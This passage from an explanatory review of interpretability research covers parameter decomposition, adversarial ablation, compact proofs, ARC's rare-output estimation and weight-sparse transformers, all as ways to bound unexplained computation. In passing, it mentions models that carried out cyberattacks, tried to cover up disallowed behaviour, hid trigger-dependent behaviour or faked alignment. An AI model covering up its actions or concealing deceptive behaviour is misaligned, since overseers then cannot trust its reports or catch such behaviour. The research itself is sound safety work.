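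The team also investigates harmful actions that models have already taken, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed behavior. An investigator can focus on what the model computed in one recorded case and doesn't have to rule out deception on every possible input. Convincing outsiders is also somewhat easier than with internal evidence alone, because the harmful behavior is already on record and interpretability only has to help explain its cause.

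## Can the remainder be accounted for or bounded?

Someone investigating one recorded action can ignore most of what a network computes. Ruling out harmful actions on untested inputs is harder, because it requires a limit on what the unexplained computation can do. Researchers have looked for such a limit by splitting up a network's weights, proving theorems about small networks, and estimating how often rare outputs occur. Others have trained networks that leave less to explain.

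### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An error node records what a dictionary of features missed on one input, so researchers need a new one for every input. Parameter decomposition moves the leftover into the weights, which are the same on every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few components as possible needed for each input. This method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable one. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter model, the first complete language model to be decomposed in this line of work.

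The method writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which measures how far its input points in the direction v and writes the result in the direction u. The last term, Δ, called the delta component, is the difference between W and the sum of the rank-one matrices. Like a sparse autoencoder's error term, it makes the equation exact by definition. Unlike that term, Δ is a fixed matrix, which researchers can inspect and shrink. Training penalizes the squared size of Δ's entries and rewards decompositions in which removing Δ does no harm.

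On ordinary text, removing Δ from every decomposed matrix raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. The size of Δ also limits its output on other inputs. At the end of training, the mean square of its entries was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. If that average holds for a 768 × 768 matrix, Δ's output can be at most about 1.2 times as long as its input, for any input. This limit is loose because Δ could reach it only if all of the error lay in one direction. If the error were spread evenly over all 768 directions, the factor would be 0.04. The limit applies to each matrix separately, and later layers could still amplify the error.

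The decomposition covers the 24 weight matrices in the attention layers and MLPs. It leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors and holds more than half of the model's parameters.

### Testing the components that seem unnecessary

On any one input, Δ is only a small part of what the explanation leaves out. The model needs about 205 components at each token, so the explanation sets aside nearly 98% of the roughly 10,000 active ones. To test whether they are really unnecessary, the researchers multiply each component by

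m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here g is the component's estimated importance on that input, from 0 to 1, and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. If the estimates are right, the output should not change much, whatever r is chosen for each component.

Switching off all the unimportant components at once would be simpler, but that test can miss a pair that cancel each other out. Removing both barely changes the output, so the test would count both as unnecessary, even though removing only one shows that the network depends on it.

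A fake explanation would also pass the simpler test. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training example that produces the right output on that example. Switching off all the other sets would then reproduce the model's output perfectly, even though the invented weights would have nothing to do with how the network works. Leaving some of the other sets partly on would show that the explanation is fake.

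Random values of r are not enough either, because they may never include a damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random values alone, carefully chosen ablations could make the decomposed model perform worse than random guessing. They therefore added an adversary, an optimization procedure that adjusts r step by step to move the predictions as far as possible from the original model's. They consider this important for finding the components that matter, and wrote in their announcement that it casts some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find.

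Random weakening raised the loss by 0.13 nats. The table shows how much more damage the adversary did, measured by KL divergence from the original model.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would diverge from the original model by at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the ablated model is far worse than this uniform model because it gives almost no probability to tokens that the original favors. The adversary achieved this without weakening any component below its estimated importance.

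### A search over ablations, not over inputs

The adversary looks for the worst ablation on a fixed sample of text. In the evaluation, it tried to find

the largest value, over all choices of r, of the average divergence on the sampled passages

The sample contained 128 passages of 512 tokens each, from the same kind of text as the training data. A worst-case claim about unfamiliar inputs would require a second search over possible passages.

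Suppose a component matters only when a certain trigger appears, and none of the sampled passages contains the trigger. The component then has zero importance throughout the sample, and the adversary can remove, keep or halve it without changing the output. Adversarial ablation can therefore expose contributions that cancel out on the sampled text, but not contributions that occur only on other text.

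An explanation of a new input also depends on the second network, which estimates how important each component is. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. It was trained on the same collection of text, and nobody has explained how it works, so its estimates might be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. But researchers can check them by ablating components on the new input and seeing which ones matter. They can do this because restoring every component and Δ reproduces the original network exactly on any input.

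Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary could exploit harmless noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive mechanisms each randomly push a logit up or down by 0.01. Together they typically change it by about 0.3. An adversary that removed only the ones pushing downward would leave an increase of about 5, although none of the mechanisms was doing anything useful. To make this harder, the researchers require the adversary to use the same r for every passage in the evaluation sample, so it has to find flaws that affect many passages.

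They suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, but have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that it should at least be robust to the ablations people would realistically perform to understand or edit the model. This is a reasonable standard for editing, but it is less reassuring for inputs designed to cause errors, because such an input might line up the noise in a way that nobody choosing ablations would.

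### Why transcoders can match the output for the wrong reasons

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, their decomposition added less loss than transcoders with a similar number of active parts. Part of this advantage came from the fact that the decomposition was trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output.

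The researchers therefore trained other transcoders to preserve the final predictions too. Some received the original model's activations at each layer, while others received activations already altered by the replacements in earlier layers. The table shows the loss, in nats, that per-layer transcoders and the decomposition added under each condition. Where the table gives a single figure for transcoders, it is the best result.

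| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders outperformed the decomposition under the conditions they were trained for, but failed badly when those changed. They had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so their combined output was right even though they imitated the individual layers inaccurately. The decomposition was more stable because it uses parts of the original weights and keeps the original neurons. Both tests used familiar text, so they show robustness to changes inside the network, but not to unfamiliar inputs.

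The decomposition was less consistent across runs with different random starts than ordinary per-layer transcoders were. The closest matches between components' directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the transcoders. The researchers are unsure whether a network has a single correct set of components. They also have not explained how components interact when several feed the same neuron, so even a decomposition with no Δ would leave some of the computation unexplained.

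The announcement of the approach, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes it as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the published evidence comes from a four-layer model.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can bound the effect of the unexplained remainder by assuming the worst case for it, whereas an adversarial search can fail to find that case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to turn explanations of small transformers into guaranteed minimum accuracies.

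Each proof has two parts: a program that calculates a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A program that always returns zero meets this requirement but is useless, while one that runs the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes too long for any large task. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to prove a high minimum accuracy with a short calculation.

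The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. The explanation is that a single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

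This explanation leaves far fewer cases to check. The researchers proved that if a network of this type is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more complicated sequences that combine them. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check even less. The table shows the average guarantee for several proofs, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two.

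| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Test sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error this causes | 28.4% | 2²² |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than testing every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof guarantees only 28.4% accuracy, although the networks are just as accurate as before. Its guarantee is lower entirely because of what the proof has to assume about the parts it does not calculate.

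Some of the loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a logit is the sum of two terms, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always zero, but a proof that minimizes each term separately gets 0 and −10, so it can only guarantee that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues avoided part of this problem by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9%.

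### Why small errors weaken a proof

Leftover noise is harder to bound. In the matrix that determines the attention scores, the strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a description that uses only that direction is almost exact. But the matrix is a product of several others. Simplifying each of those separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way gave a bound on the total error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

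The arithmetic is the same as for the 1,000 noisy mechanisms. Their contributions of 0.01 each typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof with no information about their signs has to allow for a total of 10. Recording all the signs would help, but it would make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, the problem will be worse in deep networks than in the transformers they studied, which had one layer, no MLPs and no normalization.

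The guarantees from compact proofs vary with the quality of the explanation. When a proof described the attention scores by a single direction, networks in which that direction was more dominant tended to get higher guarantees, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since an accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee and a simple one should give a shorter proof. It cites two other studies, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method.

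These proofs cover every sequence of four numbers in the range, including any absent from the training data. But they guarantee only average accuracy when all sequences are equally likely. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong. The researchers can recalculate the guarantee for another distribution over the same sequences, but it would be zero for a distribution containing only those 790,000.

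Extending this to a language model would require a formal description of the inputs and of what counts as a good output. A mathematician can define all sequences of four numbers, but nobody has a similar definition of every request a person might make.

### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is developing such estimates. It aims to analyze a network's weights to estimate how often the network does something rare, instead of running it many times and counting.

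Reliable estimates of very small probabilities could limit the risk on unfamiliar inputs much better than testing alone. If some inputs are up to a million times as common in a new setting as in testing, a million tests without a bad output give no useful limit on how likely bad outputs are there. A reliable estimate that the probability of a bad output in testing is one in a trillion would limit the probability in the new setting to one in a million.

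An earlier study by Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small trained transformers. One searched for inputs that produce the output and corrected for how unlikely they were, while the other extrapolated from the network's internal activations. Both beat plain sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation. But the search can fail when almost-right inputs give no sign of being close, as with a password.

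*Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes how the team then turned to simpler networks and a bolder conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, and they must never assume that unchecked behavior resembles behavior that has been checked.

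Estimating a probability doesn't always require samples. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, only one or two of 1,000 random inputs would exceed 3. That is too few to estimate the probability of exceeding 3 well, but the formula for the bell curve gives it directly as 0.13%.

In a deeper network, each layer changes the shape of the distribution. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track these changes with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and second-order ones describe how much each neuron varies and how pairs vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method works as follows:

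1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow a bell curve.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate how the matrix transforms the cumulants.
3. At each layer of neurons, approximate the effect of the activation function with a series, keeping cumulants only up to a chosen order.
4. Read the estimate from the cumulants of the output.

The researchers tested this on untrained MLPs with random weights. With 256 neurons per layer, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

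The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers made the last neurons output 1 if their input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a small probability. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they could estimate probabilities near two in a million with a typical relative error below 30%. That many samples would contain no such event about 99% of the time, and a single event would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The method still beat the alternatives at probabilities nearly 100 times smaller.

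### What training adds

These estimates work because random weights have little structure that an estimate could miss. Training creates specific relationships between neurons, and an estimate that leaves them out can be badly wrong.

Suppose neurons A and B are each active half the time, independently, and C is active when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three are independent, so an estimate that tracks only pairs would put the chance of all three being active at one in eight, although this can never happen. Third-order cumulants would reveal the relationship, but a layer with 256 neurons has about 16.8 million of them. If the relationship involved 20 neurons, tracking every group of 20 would be impossible. A trigger that depends on many features at once is this kind of relationship.

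The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimation algorithm "advice" about which relationships to track, and updating the advice at each step of training. If this worked for advanced models, the team expects it could reveal deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaved well on every training example. They could then also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster that had never occurred in training.

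So far, Wu and colleagues have trained only a tiny network this way. They taught an MLP with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16, without running either on examples. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They think this may be because their estimates become less reliable once training has changed the weights.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives a further reason to watch the training process. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Recording each piece of structure as training creates it might avoid the problem.

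The researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of such structure. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, a summary of an ARC release, the largest trained network that the team more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposal for detecting answers produced for unusual reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

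Current estimates are averages over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their errors are small for typical random weights, but nobody can guarantee that they are small for a particular network. No comparable formula describes real requests to a chatbot, so ARC would have to learn their distribution from examples. The researcher considers that safe because training may have shaped the model to mislead people, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This argument seems weaker for a model in public use, because attackers write requests to mislead it, and an estimate based on ordinary requests would not cover those.

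ARC has since launched a contest to improve its estimates for random networks. Trained networks and realistic inputs remain open problems.

### Training networks with fewer connections

The noise that weakens proofs comes from many small connections that have no clear purpose on a given input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried removing most of these connections during training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

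They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the training data and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss.

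The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers used this explanation to predict two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list should make it use only one, because two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02.

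Both predictions were correct. The second held in the isolated circuit, the full sparse model, and even dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that a small circuit can predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs. But the researchers chose inputs on which the known mechanism should fail, so their success does not rule out another mechanism sometimes taking over. The simplified circuit has four connections, but its parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

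A sparse network can also remain mostly unexplained. Its weights are easier to isolate than those of a dense network, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that only 12–31% of them had a single short description of what the model uses them for. Gao and colleagues found that only some parts of their circuits kept the same meaning across all the training data, and they consider a test like causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence in a circuit.

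A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger sparse models are more capable and have smaller circuits, but the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

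They have therefore begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on the ends of lines of code had a weaker effect.

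Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much compute. The explanation would then apply only to the kinds of deception the developers had thought to include. The bridges would also add their own unexplained remainder, because they translate between the two models only approximately.
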